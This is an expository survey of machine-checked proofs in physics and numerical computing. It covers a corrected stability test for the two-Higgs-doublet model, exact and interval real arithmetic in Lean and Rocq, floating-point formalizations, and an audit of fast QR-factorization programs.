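The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, has two. The model must be stable, meaning that the energy stored in its fields has a lower bound. Otherwise the fields could release energy forever. A 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a test for stability and became a standard reference.

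In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add this test to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that the test was wrong.

The energy can be written as

$$V=K_0\,J_2(k)+K_0^2\,J_4(k),$$

where $K_0>0$ is the overall size of the fields and $k$ is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relative arrangement. The 2006 paper claimed that $V$ has a lower bound exactly when, for every $k$, either $J_4(k)>0$, or $J_4(k)=0$ and $J_2(k)\ge0$.

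For any single $k$ this is correct. If $J_4$ is positive and $J_2$ negative, $V$ falls at first as $K_0$ grows, reaches its lowest value $-J_2^2/(4J_4)$, and then rises. But the test can pass even if these lowest values are unbounded below as $k$ varies.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has $J_2=k_2$ and $J_4=(1-k_1)^2$. The second is zero only at $k_1=1$. Since $k$ has length at most 1, $k_2$ is then 0 and so is $J_2$, and the model passes the test. Now take $k_1=\cos s$ and $k_2=-\sin s$ for a small angle $s$. The lowest value is

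$$-\frac{\sin^2 s}{4(1-\cos s)^2}=-\frac{1}{4\tan^2(s/2)},$$

which is about −100 at $s=0.1$, −10,000 at $s=0.01$ and −1,000,000 at $s=0.001$. The energy has no lower bound.

The 2006 test gives a separate bound for each $k$, but stability needs a single bound that holds for all $k$. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens's smoothness estimates had the same quantifier error, but here it was in the human proof, and Lean exposed it. Tooby-Smith also proved a correct test, which requires a single constant $c\ge0$ such that for every $k$, $J_4\ge0$, and $J_2^2\le4cJ_4$ whenever $J_2<0$.

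He expects the error to have little effect on later work, since it concerns only models on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the term with $J_4$. He believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. He chose the paper because it was mathematical and seemed likely to be right, so he infers that many other papers may contain errors. One case can't show how common such errors are, but his concern is reasonable.

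Researchers already knew of a gap in the original proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result about telling quantum states apart, when Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati formalized a corrected proof in 2025. They found only minor imprecisions in it.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions about a formal result in physics: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physics, and whether its assumptions are appropriate for the system in question. The proof assistant's kernel checks only the first, and answering the third also requires experiments.

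They illustrate this with a particle of positive mass $m$ and velocity $v$. They define its kinetic energy as $\tfrac12mv^2$ and prove that it is never negative. The same proof would work with $\tfrac13$ in place of $\tfrac12$, so the theorem is no evidence that the definition is right.

They recommend proving further facts that a wrong definition would fail. For example, a force of 3 newtons that pushes a 2-kilogram mass for 3 metres does 9 joules of work and brings it from rest to 3 m/s. At that speed, the correct formula for kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, gives 9 joules, but a mistaken $\tfrac13 mv^2$ gives 6. Trying to prove that work always equals the gain in kinetic energy would therefore expose the mistake.

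They also warn about theorems that sound like laws of physics but hold only because a definition already includes the conclusion. For example, a library could define force as mass times acceleration and then present "Newton's second law" as a theorem.

Tooby-Smith and Sarra think that AI systems write proofs well but are weaker at choosing definitions, and that they produce code faster than people can read it. If nobody has read the definitions, it is debatable whether anyone should trust the results. Tooby-Smith started Physlib and Sarra works for a company that builds formalization tools, so both have some interest in the field's success, but this warning runs against that interest.

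### Steel, valves and real fluids

The reactor needs much more physics than the two equations for concentration and temperature. The table lists the closest material in the projects above.

| What the reactor proof needs | Closest material |
|---|---|
| Energy balance of the tank | ideal gas law; energy is a field in a structure, with no law about it |
| Reaction rates | adsorption rates; isothermal reactors |
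| Boiling and other behaviour of real fluids | none described |
| Strength and fatigue of the steel wall | none described |
| Friction in the coolant valve | a textbook bound, as a hypothesis in a competition problem |
| Sensor and valve electronics | a first framework for analog circuits |

"None described" refers to these projects only. Someone may have formalized such material elsewhere.

A physical law can be easy to state but hard to use, as with Coulomb's law of friction, which takes only a line or two in Lean. Under this law, the friction on a moving valve stem has size $\mu N$, where $N$ is the force pressing the surfaces together and $\mu$ depends on the materials. When the stem is at rest, friction takes whatever value up to $\mu N$ keeps it there, which is why valves stick. The law is hard to use because the friction force jumps when the velocity changes sign, so the equation of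 motion isn't Lipschitz and Mathlib's existence theorem for differential equations doesn't apply.

Coulomb's law of friction can contradict Newton's laws when bodies are assumed rigid. In 1895 Paul Painlevé showed that for a rigid rod sliding on a rough surface, some combinations of angle and μ leave no finite contact force that satisfies both. A library that declared all of these assumptions as axioms would be inconsistent, whereas a structure with them as fields would have no members in those cases.

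Many engineering laws are also fits to measurements, valid over a limited range. Krippendorf and colleagues concede that fields built on such fits seem less suited to formalization, but they argue that formalization could make people write down each fit's error and range. For the valve, that would mean a structure in which μ lies between two measured values and the temperature stays within the measured range. Every theorem about the valve would then hold only within those limits.

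## Why can a theorem about real numbers not simply be run as a program?

The laws, barriers and safety margins in a reactor proof are statements about real numbers, but a controller computes with numbers of finite precision. Mathlib represents a real number by infinite sequences of fractions. Lean can prove facts about these sequences, but no program can always finish comparing two of them, so a controller defined on the reals usually can't run. Proof engineers can connect a theorem about real numbers to a runnable program in several ways, which differ in how much effort they take and what a reader has to trust. Many projects prove the theorem about real numbers and run the program in floating-point arithmetic without connecting them.

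### Real numbers as sequences

The terms of a Cauchy sequence eventually stay within any given distance of each other. The fractions 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … form a Cauchy sequence that approaches √2. Different sequences can approach the same number. For example, 1, 1, 1, … and 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … both approach 1. Mathlib's *Real numbers from Cauchy sequences* therefore defines a real number as a whole class of Cauchy sequences, any two of which differ by an amount that tends to 0. According to the page, the developers chose this construction because it makes the laws of algebra easy to prove, since sequences are added and multiplied term by term.

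Lean can execute those two operations, but not division. Mathlib takes the reciprocal of a sequence term by term unless the sequence tends to 0, in which case it defines the reciprocal to be 0. No finite part of a sequence determines whether it tends to 0. Mathlib therefore marks the reciprocal as noncomputable, along with the tests $a<b$, $a\le b$ and $a=b$.

Lean's `noncomputable` mark means that a definition exists mathematically but yields no program, usually because it uses the axiom of choice. For real numbers $a$ and $b$, either $a<b$ or not, and a Lean proof can use that fact without stopping the surrounding programs from running. But a program that depends on the comparison needs a method for determining which case holds. The axiom of choice supplies an answer without such a method, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* calls the principle "entirely antithetical to a computational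 interpretation". Mathlib's derivative also depends on choice, which selects the derivative at a point if there is one.

Here is a crude controller that opens a coolant valve fully above 350 degrees:

```lean
noncomputable def valve (T : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  if 350 < T then 1 else 0

theorem valve_le_one (T : ℝ) : valve T ≤ 1 := by
  unfold valve
  split_ifs <;> norm_num
```

The theorem that the valve never opens more than fully takes two short lines. Lean rejects the definition unless it is marked `noncomputable`, because Lean can't compile the comparison.

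Functions that don't compare real numbers do run, but their output is not very useful. Hoang (2024), in *Real.ofCauchy issue + understanding of uncomputable*, defined a function that doubles a real number and evaluated it at 2 in Lean. The output was "4, 4, 4, 4, …", the start of a sequence representing the result. Lean would not compile a test of whether the result was greater than 3, although this is easy to prove. The printed terms are also weaker evidence of the result than they look, because Mathlib's sequences include no information about how fast they converge. The sequence would still represent 4 if its first million terms were replaced by 7.

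### Deciding whether two numbers are equal

A better representation would fix the missing speed. Suppose every number came with a program that, given $n$, returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of it. Numbers that have such a program are called computable, and they include √2, π and everything else an engineer is likely to need. Equality is still undecidable, by a reduction from the halting problem:

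1. Take any program $p$. Define a number $x_p$ whose $n$th approximation comes from running $p$ for $n$ steps. If $p$ stopped at some step $k\le n$, the approximation is $2^{-k}$. Otherwise it is 0.
2. These approximations are good enough. If $p$ stops only later, at step $k>n$, the true value is $2^{-k}$, which is within $2^{-n}$ of 0.
3. The number $x_p$ is 0 exactly when $p$ runs forever.
4. A procedure that decided whether $x_p=0$ would decide whether $p$ ever stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

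If $p$ searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, then deciding whether $x_p=0$ would settle Goldbach's conjecture. A program can eventually confirm that a positive number is positive, but if it has seen only zeros so far, it can't tell whether to stop.

One can still prove particular equations. A contributor to the forum thread *Is Coq able to prove the identity x = x* explains that $x+(y+z)=(x+y)+z$ has a short proof even though both sides are infinite objects. A proof can use known facts about the numbers, so it doesn't have to rely on their digits alone, as a test would. Rocq's standard real numbers have the same limitation as Mathlib's. In *Why Coq cannot compute the equality of two Real number*, a user asked Rocq to compute whether 1 equals 2 and got back an unevaluated "if … then true else false".

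Some definitions that seem to need an inequality test can be computed without one. The larger of $x$ and 0 is defined as "if $x\ge0$ then $x$, else 0", but a program can instead take the larger of 0 and each term of the sequence representing $x$. Mathlib's maximum is therefore not marked noncomputable. Many neural networks consist only of sums, products and this function, so the obstacle for them is the missing accuracy. The valve's output cannot be computed even with that accuracy, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at 350 and every function that a program can compute on the reals is continuous. *Inequality tests in real number computation* concludes that changing how an ordinary numerical program stores its numbers cannot make it exact, since its branches and loops depend on such tests.

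### Exact real numbers in Rocq

CoRN, a Rocq library of constructive mathematics, contains real numbers that can be run as programs. Each number is a function that takes an error ε and returns a fraction within ε of the true value. To compute the sum of two numbers to within ε, the program computes a fraction within ε/2 of each and adds the fractions. The operation comes with a proof that the result is always as accurate as requested.

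Guaranteeing an accurate result slows a program down, because a small error in the output can require a much smaller one in the input. For example, the map $x\mapsto4x(1-x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1 can enlarge an error fourfold each time it is applied. If a controller applied it once a second for a day, a program that guards against the worst case would need about 172,800 extra binary digits at the start, while a chip's usual format has 53. A system that settles down needs fewer extra digits because its errors shrink, but the numerators and denominators of exact fractions still tend to get longer with every multiplication.

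Someone who evaluates the program inside Rocq needs to trust only Rocq's kernel. The comparison problem remains, so the valve would need a rule that tolerates a small error around 350.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic, which VeriPhy uses for its monitors, gives up exactness and keeps certainty by rounding a pair of bounds outwards after every operation. For the factor $e^{-M/T}$ in the reactor's reaction rate, with $M=8750$ and $T$ anywhere from 340 to 350 kelvin, it gives

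$$\frac MT\in[25,\,25.74],\qquad e^{-M/T}\in[6.6\times10^{-12},\ 1.39\times10^{-11}].$$

One short calculation proves that the factor stays below $1.4\times10^{-11}$ for infinitely many temperatures. No list of test runs could do that.

Plain intervals can be much too wide, as with $x-x$. On $[0,1]$ they bound $x(1-x)$ by 1, though its maximum is 1/4. Cutting the interval into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.375, and fifty pieces lower it to 0.26. No number of pieces gives exactly 0.25, so this method can prove that $x(1-x)\le0.26$ but never that $x(1-x)\le\frac14$. A loose bound takes much less work to prove than a tight one.

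CoqInterval is the established tool in Rocq. Melquiond's *CoqInterval* describes the tactic `interval`, which proves goals of the form $c_1\le e\le c_2$ for a real expression $e$. The version in Rocq's *coq-interval* (2026) also lists Taylor models among its methods. Taylor models lose less information because they replace a function by a polynomial plus an interval for the error.

Lean has counterparts in downstream libraries. In June 2024, Irving had a Lean tactic for inequalities between constants and asked, in *Proving sharp inequalities using interval arithmetic*, whether anyone could extend it to inequalities with a variable. LeanCert, a separate library, now handles some of those. One of its examples proves that $e^x\cos x\le3$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. A single interval is enough because $e^x$ is at most 2.72 and $\cos x$ is at most 1. LeanCert also covers roots, integrals and infinite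 tails of simple sequences. According to its documentation, a failed search is not evidence that an inequality is false.

An interval proof adds nothing to the trusted base if the kernel does the arithmetic itself. Often it doesn't, for reasons of speed.

### Refinement proofs

With an interval one can prove a fact about a formula. A controller also needs a guarantee about a program, and a refinement proof provides it by showing that the program's outputs stand in a fixed relation to a specification over the reals. Here is the valve again, with a decision that runs:

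```lean
def tooHot (q : ℚ) : Bool := decide (349 < q)

theorem tooHot_sound (q : ℚ) (T : ℝ)
    (h : |(q : ℝ) - T| ≤ 1/2) (hq : tooHot q = false) :
    T < 350 := by
  sorry
```

The program receives a fraction `q`, such as a sensor reading, and compares it with 349. Lean can execute this because a fraction is a finite object. The theorem is about the true temperature `T`, which the program does not have access to. If `q` is within half a degree of `T` and the program outputs "not too hot", then `q` is at most 349, so `T` is at most 349.5. The converse fails because the program can raise an alarm when `T` is only 348.6. This one-sided relation is usually enough for safety, and it avoids the undecidable test on real numbers.

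For a longer program, one proves such a relation for each operation and chains the results. *Conservative interval arithmetic in Lean*, the documentation of Irving's library, describes a general relation for this purpose, called `Approx`, between a type that a computer can handle and the mathematical type it approximates, such as intervals and the reals. The theorem for addition states that if one interval contains $x$ and another contains $y$, their computed sum contains $x+y$. The library implements its own floating-point numbers in software, because Lean's built-in ones are untrusted.

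The kernel checks a refinement theorem like any other theorem, but readers still have to trust whatever compiles the program. For compiled Lean code, that means Lean's compiler and runtime, while VeriPhy's users could rely on a verified compiler. Readers also have to trust hypotheses such as `h`, which is a claim about the sensor.

### Certificates and compiled evaluation

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A certificate is data that makes the checking easy. Suppose a stability proof needs $x^2-4xy+5y^2\ge0$ for all $x$ and $y$. An optimization program, running in floating point and possibly full of bugs, might suggest

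$$x^2-4xy+5y^2=(x-2y)^2+y^2.$$

Lean only has to expand the right-hand side. If the search went wrong, the two sides differ and the check fails. The identity has to hold exactly, so someone must first turn the program's decimals into fractions.

LeanCert works this way throughout. An untrusted search produces a candidate interval subdivision, root or integral bound. A checker, itself a Lean function, tests the candidate and returns true or false. A soundness theorem, proved once, shows that "true" implies the claim about real numbers. There are then two ways to prove that the checker returns true on a particular input.

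Lean's kernel can evaluate the checker step by step. This requires trusting nothing beyond the kernel, but it may be very slow for a certificate with thousands of pieces. The faster alternative, `native_decide`, compiles the checker to machine code and runs it. If the checker returns true, Lean adds that result as an axiom. LeanCert uses `native_decide` by default, but users can require kernel evaluation for a single proof or a whole file.

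The added axiom considerably enlarges the trusted base, which then includes the compiler, the runtime system (in which an AI agent found a memory error in 2026) and any faster hand-written code that a library substitutes for a definition. The Lean manual warns that if any such code disagrees with the definition it replaces, it can be used to create an invalid proof. It describes specific uses inside honest tactics as generally trustworthy. However, external checkers can't repeat these computations because they have no access to the compiler, so the strictest checking procedure rejects proofs that depend on them.

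Since Lean 4.29, readers can at least see where a proof relied on compiled code. Previously, all such proofs depended on one general axiom. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each computation would get its own axiom, so `#print axioms` now lists them individually. In the same thread, Kim Morrison proposed an explanation for `bv_decide`, a tactic that calls an outside solver for logic problems about strings of bits. Morrison wrote that users don't have to trust the solver, but they do have to trust the compiled code that verifies its certificate.

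A safety proof that others must audit should avoid compiled evaluation in its final version, even if its authors use it during development. Checking the proof without it takes more computing time, but LeanCert's kernel mode already makes this possible for some numerical claims.

### Proving over the reals and running in floats

Certigrad, a 2017 machine-learning system by Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill, came with Lean proofs that its gradients were correct over the real numbers. When it ran, it used floating-point numbers instead. SciLean, a Lean library for scientific computing, does the same. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, because a wrong sign or a missing term in a gradient makes the proof fail.

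The proof covers the formula in exact arithmetic. It doesn't cover rounding, overflow or the outside code that multiplies the matrices. Suppose a network turns two scores, 1000 and 999, into a probability:

$$\frac{e^{1000}}{e^{1000}+e^{999}}=\frac1{1+e^{-1}}\approx0.731.$$

The theorem that the result lies between 0 and 1 is true for real numbers. In ordinary double precision, however, both $e^{1000}$ and $e^{999}$ overflow to infinity, and the program divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number". Any test of whether "not a number" exceeds 350 returns false, so if the temperature estimate in the valve program had this value, the coolant would stay off.

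Declaring that floats obey the laws of the reals would make the substitution formal, but it leads to a contradiction. In double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001 and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6, so addition isn't associative. Lean could confirm the difference with compiled evaluation and then prove anything from the contradiction.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives a more careful example. AI systems that test thousands of scientific hypotheses will report many false discoveries unless they tighten their standards as they go. The LORD procedure does this with a budget. Each test spends part of the budget, and its p-value must not exceed the amount spent. Each discovery adds some back. Sargsyan proved in Lean, over the reals, that the thresholds stay within the budget, and used this to bound the rate of false discoveries.

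Sargsyan then checked the arithmetic separately in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own proof tools. The property that held over the reals failed in this check. In one two-step example, two spending fractions add up to exactly 1 after rounding, and the second threshold exceeds the remaining budget by $5.55\times10^{-17}$. An excess of that size is harmless for a 5% error rate, but it means the real-number theorem does not hold for the program.

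Either of two changes fixes this. The program can spend the smaller of the computed threshold and the remaining budget, which works for any spending fractions between 0 and 1. Alternatively, the fractions can be chosen so that they never spend part of the initial budget. If that part is at least about 0.00036, the computed threshold never exceeds the remaining budget over 10,000 tests, and the program needs no cap. Sargsyan's settings leave 8.5 and 42 times this minimum.

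Even so, the Lean and SPARK proofs are connected only by a formula that appears in both, and a person has to compare the two copies. Sargsyan acknowledges that no machine-checked refinement connects the proofs. The SPARK proof also takes as given the table of spending fractions, which ordinary code computes with logarithms and exponentials. The experiments used a third version, written in Haskell, whose thresholds matched those of the verified code bit for bit over 200,000 steps.

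## What has been proved about floating-point arithmetic and numerical methods?

Rocq has had a thorough theory of floating-point arithmetic since 2011, and Lean gained several in 2026. Both also have machine-checked error bounds for common summation and matrix algorithms. Few proofs cover every step from a differential equation to the program that solves it. The largest collection of numerical theorems, 1.7 million lines of Lean that AI agents wrote, assumes an idealized arithmetic in which no result is too large or too small to represent.

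### Rounding and the standard error model

Single precision is the common 32-bit number format. Its finite numbers have the form $\pm m\cdot 2^q$, where $m$ is a whole number below $2^{24}$ and $q$ is between −149 and 104. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. It is about 0.00003 near 350 and 64 near a billion. When an exact result falls in a gap, the chip rounds it. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and Lim, 2026) describes the four rounding rules that the IEEE 754 standard offers: down, up, toward zero, or to the nearest neighbour, with ties going to the neighbour whose $m$ is even.

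Rounding to nearest is the usual choice. It changes a result by at most a fraction $u=2^{-24}$ of its size, about six parts in a hundred million, and $u$ is called the unit roundoff. Numerical analysts build most of their error bounds on this fact, in what they call the standard model:

$$\mathrm{fl}(a\circ b)=(a\circ b)(1+\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le u.$$

Here $\circ$ is one of the four arithmetic operations and $\mathrm{fl}$ denotes the computed result.

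The model fails for very large and very small results. A result above about $3.4\times10^{38}$ overflows to infinity, and further arithmetic can turn infinity into "not a number". Below about $1.2\times10^{-38}$, the format has fewer than 24 bits for $m$, and the smallest results underflow to zero. For example, $10^{-30}\times10^{-20}$ is computed as 0, a relative error of 100%.

The order and grouping of the operations matter too. Many chips have a fused multiply-add, which computes $ax+b$ with one rounding instead of two. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) gives an example in a 24-bit format with $a=1+2^{-9}$, $x=1-2^{-9}$ and $b=-1$. The fused operation returns the exact answer, $-2^{-18}$. Separate operations return 0, because the product rounds to 1 before the subtraction. If a compiler switches from one to the other, an error bound for the original program may no longer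 apply.

### Adding a million numbers

Suppose a program adds $n$ numbers one after another. Each addition multiplies the running total by some factor $1+\delta$. The first number passes through all $n-1$ additions, and later ones pass through fewer, so the computed sum is

$$\hat s=\sum_{i=1}^n x_i(1+\theta_i),\qquad |\theta_i|\le\gamma=\frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}.$$

The error is therefore at most $\gamma\sum|x_i|$. For a million numbers in single precision, $(n-1)u$ is 0.0596 and γ is 0.0634, so the bound is about 6.3% of the sum of the absolute values.

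Real errors can come within an order of magnitude of this bound. Suppose the reactor's controller keeps time by adding 0.1 seconds to a single-precision total. After a million additions the clock reads about 100,958 seconds instead of 100,000, so it is 16 minutes fast after 28 hours. Above 65,536, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/128 apart, so 0.1 seconds is 12.8 gaps wide and every addition rounds it up to 13. These errors all have the same sign, so they never cancel.

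The bound is a fraction of the sum of absolute values, so if the numbers have mixed signs, it can be many times larger than the true sum. Changing the order of the additions helps more than changing the analysis. If the program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each number passes through only 20 additions, and the bound drops to about 0.00012%.

### Formal models of the arithmetic

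To use any of this in a proof assistant, someone has to define floating-point numbers and the chip's operations on them. Most later floating-point work in Rocq builds on Flocq, which Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond published in 2011. Flocq describes a format by a base and a function φ that gives the spacing between numbers. In base 2, a number between $2^{e-1}$ and $2^e$ belongs to the format if it is a whole multiple of $2^{\varphi(e)}$. Setting $\varphi(e)=\max(e-24,-149)$ gives single precision with no upper limit on magnitude, and a constant φ gives fixed-point numbers. A rounding theorem proved for a general φ covers both. Flocq also contains verified, executable arithmetic that handles infinities and other exceptional values.

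| Library | Formats | Does its rounded arithmetic run? |
|---|---|---|
| Flocq (Rocq) | any base and precision | yes |
| FloatSpec (Lean) | Flocq-style theory, IEEE binary formats | no, it is noncomputable |
| FLoPS (Lean) | P3109, a draft standard for machine learning | yes |
| FloatLib (Lean) | IEEE binary and decimal, P3109, custom formats | yes |
| Lean's own models | single and double precision | yes |

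FLoPS covers very small formats, in which a number may have as little as one bit of precision. Older theorems usually assume more, and Chang and colleagues checked which of them still apply. One result concerns FastTwoSum, which recovers the rounding error of an addition. For $|a|\ge|b|$ it computes

$$s=\mathrm{fl}(a+b),\qquad z=\mathrm{fl}(s-a),\qquad t=\mathrm{fl}(b-z).$$

In single precision with $a=2^{24}$ and $b=1$, the sum rounds to $2^{24}$, so $z=0$ and $t=1$, the amount lost to rounding. A program that adds these lost amounts back in can sum a million numbers far more accurately.

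P3109 also allows saturation, where a result that is too large becomes the largest finite number instead of infinity. Chang and colleagues proved that when this happens, $t$ is exactly the amount cut off, under every rounding rule. They also found that a known property of another algorithm, ExtractScalar, fails for formats with one bit of precision. They found several errors in the draft standard, which the working group has since fixed.

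Lean's built-in `Float` type could not be used in such proofs until 2026 because it was opaque to the kernel, meaning that the logic had no information about any particular value. *TorchLean* worked around this with two models of its own. One reproduces single precision bit by bit, and the other computes with real numbers and rounds after every step. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 announce models of single and double precision in Lean itself, which the developers compared with native arithmetic on standard test cases. The notes describe these models as deliberately not a full floating-point library. The models let libraries such as FloatLib connect their theorems to the numbers that Lean programs use.

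### FloatLib's bridge theorem

FloatLib's central theorem connects the bits to the real numbers. Let $R(z)$ be the nearest point to $z$ on the grid that Flocq's φ describes, and let $\mathrm{val}(x)$ be the real number that the bits $x$ stand for. For an IEEE-style format, if $x$, $y$ and their computed sum $x\oplus y$ are all finite, then

$$\mathrm{val}(x\oplus y)=R\big(\mathrm{val}(x)+\mathrm{val}(y)\big).$$

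The chip's specified addition gives the same answer as adding exactly and rounding once. A second theorem shows that $R(z)$ differs from $z$ by at most half the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers, and in single precision by at most $2^{-24}|z|$ when $|z|\ge2^{-126}$. Together, the two theorems give the standard model for one addition, with its assumptions stated explicitly. Subtraction, multiplication and fused multiply-add have matching theorems.

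The theorem needs the condition that the result is finite. In single precision, $3\times10^{38}+3\times10^{38}$ overflows to infinity. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so `val` maps infinity to 0. The grid has no upper limit, so $R$ gives about $6\times10^{38}$. Without the condition, the theorem would equate 0 with this number. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* restricts the link between TorchLean's two models in the same way.

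Applying the theorem to a whole program requires showing that every intermediate result is finite. This is easy when summing a million temperature readings below 1,000 kelvin, because the error bound implies that the running total stays below about $1.07\times10^9$. It is harder for a neural network with trained weights. Tunnell's FP, another Lean library from 2026, has checkers that certify such range conditions for sums and dot products over a whole set of inputs.

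If two positive floating-point numbers are within a factor of two of each other, their computed difference is exact. George and colleagues prove this without assuming that the result is finite, but their proof depends on the subnormal numbers below $2^{-126}$, so it fails on hardware that replaces them with zero to save time.

FloatLib's guarantee has two other limits that matter for the reactor. The reaction rate contains $e^{-M/T}$, and the library's fast exponential for binary formats has no proof that it rounds correctly. A slower version, which uses fractions, has proved upper and lower bounds. The proofs also equate one Lean function with another and do not verify the chip's instructions, so users who want the proved arithmetic have to run it in software. In the researchers' benchmark, one single-precision addition took 139 nanoseconds, compared with 23 for an established unverified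 software library.

### From one operation to an algorithm

Given a short formula and ranges for its inputs, Gappa, FPTaylor, Daisy and PRECiSA automatically bound the total rounding error and produce a proof that a proof assistant can check. They accept code without loops or with loops of fixed length. PRECiSA also covers cases where rounding changes a branch decision, as when a valve that should open above 350 stays shut because a temperature of 350.00001 rounds to 350. VCFloat2 computes similar bounds inside Rocq, and these can be used in a proof about a C program.

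The Rocq library LAProof proves error bounds for inner products, matrix-vector products and matrix products. Its rounding model accounts for underflow. In single precision, one can do this by adding to each product an absolute error of at most $2^{-150}$, half the smallest gap between representable numbers. LAProof also connects the product of a sparse matrix and a vector to C code. Its developers also verified the Jacobi method, which solves a system of equations by repeatedly updating each unknown from the others. Their theorem covers the stopping test and a check against overflow.

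Immler's solver in Isabelle, which certified the Lorenz computations, accounts for both rounding error and the error from taking finite time steps. OpenMath, a 2026 project in Lean, has complete proofs of 84 of the 175 statements in a textbook on numerical methods for ordinary differential equations.

### A verified program for the wave equation

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, went further down the chain than anyone before them. They proved in Rocq, with help from automatic provers, that a C program approximates the solution of the one-dimensional wave equation, which describes a pressure pulse in a pipe or a vibrating string. The program keeps a value $p_i$ for each point of a grid and steps forward in time by the rule

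$$p_i^{k+1}=2p_i^k-p_i^{k-1}+a\,(p_{i+1}^k-2p_i^k+p_{i-1}^k),\qquad a=\Big(\frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\Big)^2,$$

where $c$ is the wave speed, Δ*t* the time step and Δ*x* the grid spacing.

Even in exact arithmetic, the rule is an approximation. Its error shrinks as the grid gets finer, provided the wave crosses no more than about one grid cell per time step. Otherwise the computed values can grow without limit.

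The rounding error needs a cleverer argument. A crude estimate adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the bound then more than doubles at every step, which makes it useless after a few dozen. But an error made at one grid point spreads by the same rule as the wave itself. Suppose a unit error enters at one point, and let $S_l$ be the sum of its effects over the whole grid $l$ steps later. When the rule is summed over all points, the term with $a$ cancels and leaves

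$$S_{l+1}=2S_l-S_{l-1},\qquad S_0=1,\ S_{-1}=0,$$

so $S_l=l+1$. If none of the individual effects is negative, this is also the sum of their absolute values. Rounding errors of at most ε per point and step then add up to at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+2+\dots+(k+1))=\frac{\varepsilon\,(k+1)(k+2)}{2}$$

after $k$ steps. With $\varepsilon=10^{-14}$ and a million steps, that is 0.005.

The argument depends on a non-obvious lemma that the effects are never negative. *Trusting Computations* (2012), a longer account of the same project, acknowledges help with this lemma from Manuel Kauers, Veronika Pillwein and Bruno Salvy.

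Heat flow in the tank wall would need another proof of this kind. Both error analyses would change, because heat spreads and fades whereas waves travel. The proof would also have to cover a real wall, which is three-dimensional and made of more than one material.

### VSCL

VSCL, the Lean library that Fountoulakis and colleagues are building, is the broadest attempt so far to formalize numerical analysis. Its main source is Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*. The snapshot of 9 November 2026 contains claims from all 28 chapters, on topics including summation, matrix factorizations, least squares, Newton's method and the fast Fourier transform. It also has material from the first four chapters of each of two other books, one on high-dimensional probability and one on finite-volume methods, which divide space into cells and track what flows between them.

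The finite-volume part covers two methods for diffusion, which follows the same equation as heat conduction. The explicit method is simple but unstable if the time step is too long. For a one-dimensional model of a stainless steel wall with a one-millimetre grid, the step must be at most about an eighth of a second. The Crank–Nicolson method avoids this limit by solving a system of equations at every step.

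The library covers claims from all 28 chapters but does not prove every one. Some are proved as printed. Others are false, and for these the library gives a formal counterexample and proves a corrected version. The rest are deferred because the source is imprecise or relies on other work.

VSCL has 1,700,804 nonblank lines of code, close to the size of Mathlib. But only about 48,000 of them begin a theorem or lemma, compared with 182,000 in Mathlib, perhaps because VSCL's proofs are harder or just wordier. AI agents wrote the statements and proofs, and other agents compared each statement with the book before any agent tried to prove it. Fountoulakis and colleagues concede that separate reviewers can make the same mistake. A reader checking the library's definitions has far more text to read than in any project described so far. For one case study, on randomized algorithms, the researchers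 published 35 proved statements separately so that people can compare them with the original survey.

The theorems do build on one another. The error bound for multiplying matrices uses the one for a matrix and a vector, which uses the one for dot products, which uses the analysis of summation. At the bottom is the standard model. Here is a simplified version of such an assumption, which is not VSCL's own code:

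```lean
-- fl rounds a real number; u is the unit roundoff
structure StandardModel (fl : ℝ → ℝ) (u : ℝ) : Prop where
  err : ∀ x, ∃ δ, |δ| ≤ u ∧ fl x = x * (1 + δ)
```

Rounding to 24 bits with unlimited exponents satisfies this condition with $u=2^{-24}$. Single precision does not, because it rounds $10^{-50}$ to 0, which would require δ = −1. A theorem that assumes `StandardModel` is therefore correct and useful, but it does not describe any real machine. VSCL's bounds all assume that no operation overflows or underflows, and Fountoulakis and colleagues list the connection to concrete arithmetic as future work.

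FloatLib now provides part of that connection. Since October 2026, its repository has contained a standard-model theorem for single precision, double precision and two 16-bit formats. Someone still has to show, for each program, that its values stay in range and that the compiler has not regrouped the operations. Graphics processors are also difficult because manufacturers don't always disclose how their specialized matrix units round.

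### Five fast programs that passed their tests

The same paper reports an audit that illustrates why such theorems are useful. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, held a competition for fast QR factorization. This writes a matrix $A$ as $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R$ is zero below its diagonal. Engineers use it to solve equations and fit models to data. The organizers checked that $QR$ reproduced $A$ and that $Q$ had perpendicular columns, both within a tolerance that grows with the matrix's size, and then ranked the entries by speed. The winner was 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's routine.

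Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the top five entries on 1,050 new cases from the organizers' own generator, with the organizers' own checker.

| Program | Rank | Failures in 1,050 new cases | Kinds of matrix with failures (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1 | 155 | 9 |
| Entry | 2 | 46 | 2 |
| Entry | 3 | 327 | 9 |
| Entry | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Entry | 5 | 357 | 10 |
| NVIDIA baseline | – | 0 | 0 |

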